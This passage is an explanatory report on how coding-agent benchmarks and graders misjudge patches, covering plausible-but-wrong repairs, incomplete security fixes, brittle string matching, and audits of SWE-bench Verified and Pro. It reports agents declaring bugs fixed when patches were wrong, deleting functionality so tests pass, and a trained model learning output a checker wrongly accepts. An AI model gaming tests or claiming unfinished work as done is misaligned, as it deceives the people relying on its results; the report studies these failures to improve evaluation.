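Gao ran 118 repair episodes on 31 tasks, including the flush repair, using two small open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2 24B. An episode counted as a supported completion if the agent edited the code, declared the work finished, and passed two named checks on the final version. Adding up the study's nine groups of episodes gives 33 supported completions, several of which still contained faults.

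In one, both models changed how pytest retrieves a recorded warning of a given type, replacing `issubclass(w.category, cls)` with `w.category is cls`. The new condition accepts only an exact match, so a general request for any warning no longer finds a more specific one. Both visible checks passed and the agents declared the bug fixed, but the patch failed pytest's broader test suite. In another task, Qwen repaired the sorting of database records by an inherited key and passed all six final checks. It had also deleted a return statement, so Django stopped using the documented default order for related records. Existing Django tests outside those six caught that fault. Running more of a project's own tests would have helped in both cases, but not with the flush patch, which passed every additional official test that Gao had selected.

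Other edits stopped the test runner from starting, which can happen in projects such as Django or pytest because the runner uses the code under repair. Besides the Devstral edit described earlier, three Qwen runs on the same Django issue blocked startup, although those agents didn't claim success. In a separate pytest task, Qwen changed a function next to the faulty one and dropped its return value. Pytest calls that function at startup, so it crashed before reaching any test. When Gao restored only the return value, pytest ran again. Three control tests passed, but the test for the requested repair failed because the original bug, which the crash had hidden, was still there.

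Two further experiments left out the repair work and tested only how models read evidence. Gao gave models records of finished test runs and asked them to report the facts and give a verdict. In one condition of the first experiment, which used 25 checks from 13 tasks, a Qwen3 model reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 answers but gave the correct verdict in only 32. In the other eight, it had the facts right but wrongly declined to decide. The second experiment, which used 16 checks and two models, showed that a correct verdict can come with an inaccurate report. All 122 verdicts the models gave were correct, but 16 of those answers misreported the facts and another 11 claimed more than the evidence supported.

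These counts don't estimate how common such failures are, as Gao says. The tasks were chosen to suit the mechanisms under study, both repair models are small, and many of the follow-up tests came after Gao had seen the patches. The study is useful for its individual cases, where changing one line of code or of a test shows why a check passed.

### Plausible and correct patches

Research on automated program repair had the same problem before coding agents existed. Early systems such as GenProg made many small changes to a program and kept a version that passed its tests. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) rechecked the published patches of three such systems. It called a patch *plausible* if it produced correct outputs for every input in the test suite, and *correct* if it repaired the defect.

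| System | Patches analysed | Plausible | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs. By this analysis, it had correctly repaired two.

Most of the GenProg patches were accepted despite giving wrong output on the tests' own inputs, because many of the test scripts didn't check the program's output. In libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the tools returned an exit status of zero, and 137 of the 155 accepted patches gave wrong output on the test inputs. Qi and colleagues call such a test a *weak proxy* because it checks a property that may or may not accompany correct output.

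The tests for the PHP interpreter had a different fault, which resembles the startup failures in Django and pytest. The script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and GenProg's harness ran it with the patched interpreter, so a bad patch could break the script meant to test it. The harness also checked only part of the returned status, and that part could be zero after a crash. When Qi and colleagues ran the tests properly, only 29 of the accepted PHP patches passed them all.

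Most of the remaining gap, between plausible and correct patches, comes from missing test cases. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Often the suite used a feature only in the one test that exposed its bug, so removing the feature made every test pass. For one bug, a faulty integer overflow check in libtiff, the patches removed the check and reopened an old vulnerability that could let an attacker run code. To show how weak the tests were, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for three, at least as many as any of the systems they were checking.

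They also repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those, it produced none. Better tests stopped the false passes but didn't help GenProg find correct repairs, probably because it could generate few of them. Today's agents can generate more, as the Devstral flush patches show, so rejecting a bad patch is more likely to lead to a good one.

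### Security patches that stop the crash

Missing cases matter most in security work, since attackers look for inputs that nobody tested. A benchmark for security repairs usually supplies a *proof of concept*, an input that triggers the flaw, and accepts a patch if that input no longer does harm. In *PatchBench* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks in SEC-bench, a set of 300 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, on a budget of at most $5 per task. The researchers doubted that this showed robust repair, because the agent may have remembered the public fixes, and a patch can suppress one crash while leaving the flaw in place or breaking normal use.

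Le and colleagues measured how far the two standards diverge. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. Three Claude models, running in the open-source agent OpenCode, worked on all 112. Each patch had to build, survive ten runs of every proof of concept, and pass the project's existing tests. The researchers then ran it against the tests that the developers had added with their own fix, like the one for PHP's `range`.

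| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the existing tests | Passed the developers' new tests | Crash-stopping patches that failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The existing tests barely separated good patches from bad ones. On the 62 Go bugs with Sonnet 4.0, giving the agent the proof-of-concept program that triggered the crash raised the share of patches that stopped the crash from 69.4% to 95.2%. The share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

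Some patches in the table's last column are probably correct ones that were falsely rejected, because a developers' test may require one reasonable behaviour where another would do. Le and colleagues also found false rejections caused by the grading process. When an agent had edited the same test file as the developers, the new tests sometimes failed to install, and the harness recorded a correct patch as a failure. Their final setup restores those files before grading.

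Attacking the patched program again tests the patch without relying on the developers' preferences. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a repair system that does this. In 41% of its runs, a patch blocked the exploit used to create it, but the system later got past the patch with another exploit for the same vulnerability. Each bypass worked when executed, which is strong evidence that the repair was incomplete. The researchers prompted for exploits that differed in substance but didn't automatically check that they did, so some may be close variants of the original.

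An insecure patch can also pass functional tests that never try an attack. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent frameworks on 150 Python security tasks, all with the older and fairly weak model GPT-4o-mini, and got 1,030 usable runs. They found 252 patches that passed the syntax and functional checks but triggered a warning from a static analysis tool or a scoring rule for risky code. They reviewed these by hand and confirmed 170 as insecure, including 39 in which the agent had added a relevant but incomplete defence.

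In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent had left out a necessary protection. In one task, a program built a shell command from outside input, which let users insert their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. In another 52 cases the agent introduced a new vulnerability, and in 36 its defence was too weak. Some frameworks had reviewer agents, but these didn't stop the confirmed failures.

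Dividing 170 by 1,030 would not give a meaningful failure rate, because Bai and colleagues picked tasks partly to find new kinds of failure and the total includes patches that failed the functional checks. Their method would also miss any flaw that neither automatic screen flagged.

Newer models still make this mistake on difficult vulnerabilities. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a 1Password study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May 2026, in software including Chrome and the Linux kernel. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known route to the exploit and made no mistaken change to the program's behaviour. Both models had low success rates. They often closed only some of the routes, or added a fragile guard that passed the tests but left the underlying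 flaw. The researchers chose the vulnerabilities for their complicated fixes, so ordinary bugs should be easier. The two models also graded the patches, and people reviewed only their disagreements, so an error that both models made could have gone unnoticed.

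## What goes wrong when a grader compares text?

Many graders check only the text that a model or program produces, not the code itself. Some compare a final answer with an expected string, such as "0.5" for a data-analysis task. Some search a program's output for a phrase such as "build succeeded". Others parse a test log line by line to work out which tests passed. All three methods can accept wrong work or reject correct work, because similar text can mean different things and a program can report the same result in many ways.

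### Searching for a phrase

Suppose a grader reads the test log of a Rust project, where the standard tool ends each group of tests with a summary such as "12 passed; 0 failed". The grader accepts the work if it finds the second half of that line:

```python
accepted = "0 failed" in log
```

The characters "0 failed" also occur inside "10 failed", so the grader accepts a run with ten failures.

| Summary in the log | Grader's verdict | Outcome |
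|---|---|---|
| 12 passed; 0 failed | Success | Correct pass |
| 9 passed; 3 failed | Failure | Correct rejection |
| 2 passed; 10 failed | Success | False pass |
| 0 passed; 0 failed | Success | False pass (no test ran) |
| 12 passed | Failure | False rejection |

The last row shows what happens if someone reuses the grader on a Python project. Pytest leaves zero counts out of its summary, so a clean run never contains the phrase. The grader would reject every clean run and accept runs with 10, 20 or 30 failures.

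Requiring that no digit comes before the zero would fix the "10 failed" case but not the empty run. It would also miss a failure in a log with several summaries. The Rust tool prints a summary for each group of tests, so a clean first group satisfies the search even if the second group fails.

The phrase may also say nothing about the tests. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system and compiler written by AI, warns against steps that print a success line unconditionally. A shell script can do this with one wrong separator:

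```bash
run_tests; echo "ALL TESTS PASSED"
```

The semicolon runs the second command whatever the first one returned. With `&&` in its place, the message would appear only after a success.

### Comparing a final answer

The best measurements of answer matching come from mathematics, where developers train language models by rewarding answers that agree with a reference. A *rule-based checker* extracts the final answer, standardizes its format and compares it with the reference by fixed rules. The error rates below don't carry over directly to coding tasks, but a checker can make the same errors on a coding task whose answer is a number or a short string.

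Most errors are false rejections. A checker that compares strings will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, and one that ignores units will reject "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on questions from four mathematical datasets, using labels from GPT-4o as the correct ones. Over 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right (their *precision*), but they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average (their *recall*), and recall fell to 78% on the hardest dataset. One checker also had lower recall on stronger models, apparently because those models solved harder questions whose answers are more difficult to match.

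In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked two language models to re-judge 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had marked wrong. The two models agreed that 38.5% of the answers were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. A rejection from this checker was therefore fairly weak evidence that the answer was wrong. The most common cause of the wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting, such as missing spaces, and by notation. The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, while the 14% that Huang and colleagues' checkers missed is a share of correct answers, so the two figures don't conflict.

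A checker's settings can greatly change how many correct answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports an audit that gave several checkers the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Acceptance rates across four configurations ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on almost half of the answers, so two teams could report using the same checker and still be grading by different rules.

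A grader can also miss a correct answer before the comparison starts. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), an audit of automatic measurements of agent behaviour, a Llama model left out the required answer line in 25 of 840 chemistry runs, though it stated the correct value in prose in 17 of those 25. Answers written like "192 million" needed a separate rule to handle the unit.

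False passes are much rarer with these checkers, but they do occur. The audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey found one that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. A relative tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have exactly this effect. Such a rule accepts an answer a for a reference r if

|a − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|,

and for an error of 1 this holds as soon as r reaches 10,000. The tolerance is sensible for a measured length. For a count of database rows it would hide a classic programming mistake.

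### Working out which tests passed

A log parser has a harder job than an answer checker, because it has to recover a whole list of test names and results from text meant for people. SWE-bench uses a separate parser for each project, built from regular expressions (patterns that describe the shape of a piece of text). Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found that these parsers often misread their logs. When a Django test has a description, the log spreads its result over two lines:

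```text
test_immutable_content_type (admin_inlines.tests.TestInlineAdminForm)
Regression for #9362 ... ok
```

The parser looked for a line ending in "ok" and took everything before the dots as the test's name. So the benchmark's list of required tests contained one called "Regression for #9362". In another Django task, 55 pass-to-pass tests had similar parsing errors.

Yu and colleagues wrote a parser that looks back through earlier lines for the real name. It changed the recorded test lists for 54% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers had approved, and for about the same share of the smaller SWE-bench Lite.

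The false passes came from tests that the original parser hadn't recorded properly. If a test is missing from the required list, a patch can break it and still count as a success. With the corrected lists, Yu and colleagues found 79 wrong patches in Verified and 64 in Lite that the benchmark had counted as passing. These figures exclude other wrong patches they found by adding new tests.

Log parsers cause false rejections too. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that strict parsers often mark working code as wrong because of small formatting differences. *Beyond Final Code* (2025), an analysis of errors by eight software agents, found a task from the astronomy library astropy in which every agent passed all the tests but SWE-bench marked each one as unresolved. The maintainers have since fixed this error. In two other astropy tasks, the tests failed during setup or collection,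 so SWE-bench should have given no verdict, but it marked all eight agents as failing.

Some logs can't be parsed reliably even with better patterns. According to *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which extends the benchmark to other programming languages, some Java projects run tests in parallel and mix their output without separators. Some test names contain a timestamp or a random suffix, so the name in the required list never appears again. Others switch between lower and upper case between runs. *Multi-SWE-bench* converts all names to lower case, which solves the last problem unless a project has two tests whose names differ only in case.

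The alternative is to have the test runner write its results to a structured file, with a separate field for each test's name and status, and compare that file with a list of the tests that should have run:

```python
not_passed = [t for t in expected if results.get(t) != "passed"]
accepted = len(expected) > 0 and not not_passed
```

This code doesn't rely on matching a phrase that it could misread. A test that crashed, never started or disappeared from the project has no "passed" entry, so it blocks acceptance. Without the check on the length of `expected`, an empty list would pass, as in Jeon's release gate. *Switch-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents switch between unfinished tasks, similarly counts a required test only if the runner collected it, ran it and recorded a pass.

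Even with structured results, the grader may read a report left over from an earlier run if the runner crashes before writing a new one, so the harness should delete the old file first. The code above also returns a rejection when a test is missing. To record "no verdict" instead, a grader has to separate missing tests from failed ones. If only a log is available, the harness can at least check that it is complete. *SWE-Bench++* (2025), a system that builds benchmark tasks automatically, checks before parsing that the runner finished, printed individual test names and covered the intended part of the suite.

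### Tests that demand unstated details

A grader can parse every test result correctly and still reject good work because the test compares text too strictly. One Django issue concerns a date-selection widget that crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The hidden test requires the widget to return exactly the string "0-0-0" (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*), but the issue never mentions that string. For other invalid dates, the widget already returns whatever the user submitted. A fix that does the same here prevents the crash but fails the test.

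*Relic* (2026), a paper on agents that work together in organisations, distinguishes hidden test cases from hidden requirements. If a task asks for a program that handles all valid JSON, a grader may fairly test it on a JSON file that the agent has never seen. But if a task asks only for an error log, a grader that accepts just one unpublished wording has added a hidden requirement.

Running the reference solution won't expose a test that requires details missing from the instruction, because the solution contains the same details. *SETA* (2026), a system that generates tasks for agents working in a terminal, gives an example. One task asked for a script that archives a folder of projects and writes a report. The instruction described the report only in ordinary language, but the tests required four literal values that it never mentioned. One model had written both the tests and the reference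 solution, so they agreed. Another model failed the same two tests in all five of its independent runs.

Aggarwal and Hu searched SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, for tests that reject reasonable correct fixes. They did this without running any code, and measured how reliable the search was. They gave two language models the tests and the text that an agent receives, but not the project's code or the reference solution. Each model had to imagine competent developers who had read the description but not the tests, and decide whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as overspecified only if both models said that some such fix would fail.

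Aggarwal and Hu checked the pair of models on 206 tasks that earlier human audits or agents' results suggested were either overspecified or sound. The models flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks, a recall of 89%, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 94 sound ones. Precision was 96%, but overspecified tasks made up more than half of this sample. The models then flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified. If their error rates were the same there, about 86% of those flags would be right. That estimate may be too high, since the 206 tasks were mostly clear cases. The models also flagged 35% of the public tasks in Pro, but Aggarwal and Hu had no known sound tasks there to measure false alarms.

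Reading alone also misses some faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of SWE-Bench Pro, first used a language model to compare instructions, tests and reference solutions without running anything. After human review, this audit flagged 161 tasks for various defects. Running four agent configurations on every task and examining the failures then added 39 tasks that the audit had missed.

### What looser matching gains and loses

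An exact-match grader accepts only one output. Loosening the match makes it accept additional outputs, so false rejections can only decrease and false passes can only increase. How much this improves the grader, if at all, depends on which outputs are added.

Even ignoring spaces can make a grader accept wrong answers. This is usually harmless, but if a task asks for a list of numbers separated by spaces, the grader will treat "1 23" and "12 3" as the same answer.

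Aggarwal and Hu measured this trade-off on real tests. They asked a model to loosen only the unstated requirements in the flagged tasks of Verified. Each new test still had to fail on the unrepaired code, pass on the reference solution and accept the patches that had passed before. They then took 2,186 patches from the top 30 leaderboard submissions that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% of these patches passed the looser tests.

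Some of those patches were surely wrong, because a weaker test passes more patches whether or not the original was unfair. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of them, the patches Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test covered. One loosened test for pylint would accept any absolute path containing the tool's name, including a wrong one such as `/tmp/pylint`.

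When the model was allowed to leave tests unchanged and didn't see the judges' explanations, it changed none of the control tests. On flagged tasks, 49% of the patches that had failed the original tests passed the loosened ones. The original tests therefore probably rejected a good deal of correct work, though exactly how much is uncertain. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so its agreement with the judges' verdicts is not independent confirmation.

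If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 would change rank, by up to 10 places. That would mean unstated details were lowering some agents' scores more than others', perhaps because some agents are better at recalling the original fix or guessing its conventions.

A model that judges meaning can recognise that "180 minutes" is 3 hours without anyone writing a rule for it. Guan and colleagues also applied this approach to test logs, using an agent that reads the raw output and runs the code itself. But a model is a less predictable grader, and confident wording can mislead it. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers to a set of mathematics problems and accepted no wrong ones. A language model did worse on both measures, rejecting 16.2% of correct answers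 and accepting 33.6% of wrong ones. Other model judges err mostly by rejecting correct answers. One accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones.

Huang and colleagues combined the two methods by having a small model recheck only the answers that the rule-based checker rejected. Recall rose by about 3 percentage points and precision stayed above 98%. Using the combination as the reward in training raised a model's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. The small model can't correct the rule-based checker's false passes, because it rechecks only rejected answers. It can also add false passes of its own. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with a version specially trained for checking, the new checker was more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the model being trained learned to produce text that the checker wrongly accepted.

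## How common are faulty verifiers in agent benchmarks?

Faulty verifiers are common in the best-known coding benchmarks. At least a sixth of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified seem to have serious faults in their tests or descriptions, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Researchers who retested accepted patches have rejected up to a fifth of them. These rates measure different things, so ranking or combining them would be a mistake.

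### What the audits count

An audit can count faulty tasks, tests that reject valid work, tests that accept wrong work, or accepted patches that later turn out to be wrong. The choice matters even within one experiment. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches from the top 30 leaderboard submissions. All of these patches had passed the original tests, and 2,184 failed the new ones. That result gives at least three different rates:

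- 2,184 / 11,041 = 19.8% of the accepted patches failed.
- 2,184 / (30 × 500) = 14.6 percentage points, the average loss in score.
- 251 / 500 = 50.2% of the tasks had at least one accepted patch that failed.

The last rate also tends to rise with the number of submissions, since each one is another chance to expose a weak test. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared 33 studies of how well tests identify correct patches. They chose not to calculate an overall rate of wrong patches because the studies drew their samples and defined correctness differently.

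The choice of sample also affects which errors an audit can find. A team that examines tasks that models fail will mostly find tests that reject good work. A team that re-tests accepted patches can find only false passes. Both errors affect a benchmark score, but in opposite directions. If C is the share of tasks on which the agent's work is correct, F the share that are false passes and R the share that are false rejections, then

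score = C + F − R.

A score can therefore be about right even if many of the individual verdicts are wrong.

### The screening of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified because the original SWE-bench rejected too many valid solutions. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers labelling each one. They judged whether the issue description left out too much detail and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. They graded each problem from 0 to 3, and a grade of 2 or more from any reviewer was enough to remove the task.

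The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the final 500 from the rest, including as many of the harder ones as possible. Discarding many tasks at this stage isn't unusual. *GameSWE* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of modifications to video games, kept 150 of 250 candidate tasks.

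The 61.1% figure probably overestimates the share of tasks with unfair tests, because one reviewer's objection was enough to flag a task. Suppose each reviewer independently objected to one sound task in ten. Three reviewers would then remove 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of the sound tasks. OpenAI accepted this loss to be more confident in the tasks that remained. GPT-4o's score with the best open-source agent setup OpenAI tried rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the gain didn't come only from a larger share of easy tasks.

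Reviewers screened much less for false passes. They could use a free-text field to report that a wrong solution could easily pass a test, but neither of the two graded questions covered this. So "verified" meant that a correct patch had a fair chance of passing, but it was only weak evidence that a passing patch was correct.

### OpenAI's second look at SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, so it audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

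They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded particular implementation details, such as the unstated function name in the pylint task. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description had left out. A further 5.1% had other faults. The first two kinds of fault both cause false rejections.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed. If the reviewers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty. That is consistent with the 23% that Aggarwal and Hu flagged across the whole benchmark.

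The same selection would have hidden most false passes. If a test accepts almost any patch, o3 will pass it consistently, and the task will never enter the sample. The audit is therefore good evidence that SWE-bench Verified rejected correct work, but it provides almost no evidence about how much incorrect work the benchmark accepted.

### Contamination

The audit also found *contamination*, where a model saw the benchmark's problems or solutions during training. This was likely because SWE-bench uses public repositories. To test for it, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and original fix, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns. A judge model rated how much each of the three models revealed about the task. For the worst cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself.

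All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one Django task from little more than its identifier. OpenAI didn't report how many tasks were affected.

Contamination is a separate problem from a faulty verifier. If a model remembers a correct fix and submits it, the tests correctly accept it, but the pass isn't evidence that the model could have solved a new problem. Wu and colleagues point out that a new task can have weak tests, and that a strong test suite can grade a task whose solution was in the training data. Jarmak treats contamination, the strength of the oracle and the match with real work as three separate questions about a score, and warns that having many annotators doesn't settle any of them.

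However, the two problems interact. If a test requires a name that the description never gives, a model that remembers the original fix can pass while a better programmer fails, so the test partly measures memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require an `edit_only` parameter, which the description doesn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

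In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It recommended that other developers do the same and use SWE-Bench Pro for the time being.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro looked like a sensible replacement. Its paper, *SWE-Bench Pro*, describes 1,865 problems from 41 codebases, some of them private. The required changes are much larger, averaging 107 lines across four files. A professional engineer reviewed every problem, clarified the description, removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that a solution was possible. GPT-5 had the highest score when the benchmark came out, 23.3%, according to Scale AI's page on the paper.

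Eight months later, the best score on the 731 public tasks was 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports an audit of those tasks. It began with an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks:

- AI agents based on Codex investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a real gap in the description from one that a competent developer could fill. A researcher then made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731.
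- Five experienced engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between these two results. It could be too low, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. But the engineers knew they were reviewing suspicious tasks, which may have made them more likely to find fault. "Not broken" was not their most common label for any of the 286 tasks.

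The faults fell into four main categories. Overly strict tests, descriptions that omit a requirement, and misleading descriptions all tend to cause false rejections. Tests with low coverage cause false passes, because they accept incomplete fixes. The AI-assisted review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this last category, while the engineers made it the most common label for 9.4%. Subtracting gives a rough division of the total:

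| Review | Broken tasks | Mainly false passes | Mainly false rejections and other faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 27.4% | 4.1% | 23.3% |
| Five engineers per task | 34.1% | 9.4% | 24.7% |

The division is approximate because one task can have several faults. Even so, the two reviews have nearly the same figures in the last column, and most of the gap between their totals comes from weak tests. Weak tests are harder to find because a reviewer has to think of a wrong patch that would pass, whereas a test that rejects a good patch leaves a failure to investigate.

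Models can pass some "broken" tasks. If no model could pass the tasks in the last column, the highest possible score would be about 76%, but the best model had already reached 80.3%. It may have guessed or remembered the missing detail, or the tests may have rejected only some of the correct solutions.

Other audits found similar rates of faulty tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes a separate check of the whole set that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Aggarwal and Hu put the share of overspecified tasks higher, at 35%.

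OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Scale AI, which made the benchmark, doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the audit. According to the code repository's notes, it had already removed several tests in February 2026 that were outdated or included by mistake. Some of these required the year to be 2025, so they would have rejected correct work after that year.

### Testing accepted patches again

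The OpenAI audits mostly found false rejections. To measure false passes, researchers must re-examine patches that a benchmark accepted. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined 877 such patches produced by three agents for SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench ran only the test files that the developers had changed along with their fix, so a patch could break something covered by another file and still pass. Wang and colleagues first ran all the developers' existing tests, and 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed. They had excluded unreliable tests and failures that concerned only coding style, so these 68 patches are strong cases of false passes. Removing them lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

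Wang and colleagues then built PatchDiff, a tool that searches for differences between an agent's patch and the developers' fix. It prompts a language model with both patches to write a test that passes on one and fails on the other. It keeps a test only if the result is the same in all 20 runs on each version. PatchDiff found a difference in 260 patches, or 29.6%.

This doesn't mean that 29.6% of the patches were wrong. Let A(x) be what the agent's version does with an input x, D(x) what the developers' version does, and R(x) the set of results that the requirement allows. PatchDiff looks for cases where

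A(x) ≠ D(x),

but the agent's patch is wrong only if

A(x) ∉ R(x).

The requirement may allow several results or not cover the input, and the developers' fix may also be wrong. In one task, SymPy, a mathematics library, left out the comma that Python needs in a one-element tuple. The agent's patch adds a comma only when there is exactly one element. The developers' version always adds a comma, so for an empty tuple the code shown in the paper would write `(,)`, which isn't valid Python. A test that treats the developers' output as correct would reject the agent's better result.

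In other cases the difference clearly shows an error. Another SymPy issue was that the program wrongly reported imaginary coordinates in an ordinary point when automatic evaluation was off. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check when evaluation was off, so the program also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff exposed the error by creating such a point.

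Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 differing patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51, often because the issue description was too vague. To estimate an overall rate, they applied the 22 in 77 to all 260 and added the patches that failed the developers' tests but showed no difference in PatchDiff:

260 × 22/77 ≈ 74, and (74 + 23) / 877 ≈ 11%.

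By this estimate, about 11% of the accepted patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by a little over six points. But the estimate counts every undecided patch as acceptable. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

Better reviewers might not settle all of these cases. Wu and colleagues cite an older study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 automatically generated patches, and all five agreed on only 118. In another study they cite, generated tests found differences in 16 of 257 patches that earlier reviewers had labelled correct. On closer inspection, ten of those labels were wrong and the other six differences were false alarms.

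### A fifth of accepted patches rejected

*SWE-ABS*, which supplied the three rates above, aimed to produce stricter tests that could decide such cases automatically. It first had GPT-5 write tests for each issue, loosened those that seemed tied to the developers' own code, and added more for code that no test had reached. It then had GPT-5 write *mutants*, altered versions of the correct fix, and three language models voted on whether each mutant was still correct. If a wrong mutant passed, GPT-5 wrote a test to catch it, and if a correct one failed, GPT-5 loosened the test responsible.

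The final tests rejected 19.78% of the accepted patches. A rate of 19.71% also circulates, and Wu and colleagues prefer the counts because versions of the summary differ. The top submission fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and from first place to fifth. The average loss was 16.5 points on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 14.6 on Verified, so a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests.

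The rejected patches are incorrect, as Yu, Cao and colleagues describe them, only if the new tests are fair. One of their examples is a Django change that passes a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables have to be text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, though they would crash on a password stored as a number. That crash is an error only if Django is supposed to accept such a password, and the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention whether it is.

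Yu, Cao and colleagues checked the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 tasks in which a test required something specific to the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the main results. They also reported that excluding those 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, which is about 15% of the total.

The 53 corrected tasks account for 501 rejections, an average of 9.5 each, compared with 3.8 for the other 447. Agents may make more mistakes on those tasks, or some of the corrected tests may still be too strict. A manual study of 100 rejected patches doesn't resolve this, because it sorted them into types of error, mostly faulty logic (47%) and incomplete fixes (35%), and reported no category for valid patches that the tests had wrongly rejected.

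The measured rate also depends on how thoroughly researchers search for errors. The extra tests from *UTBoost*, the project that corrected SWE-bench's log parsers, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. A low count from a weak search doesn't mean the remaining patches are correct.

The studies suggest that SWE-bench Verified rejects correct patches and accepts incorrect ones often enough to affect its rankings. With Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests, each leading submission would pass 33 to 60 more tasks, raising its score by 6.6 to 12 percentage points. The stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* would lower scores by an average of 14.6 points. Both figures are probably too high, because the first counts every newly accepted patch as right and the second counts every newly rejected patch as wrong. The two kinds of error would partly cancel out in the total score, but not equally for each agent.

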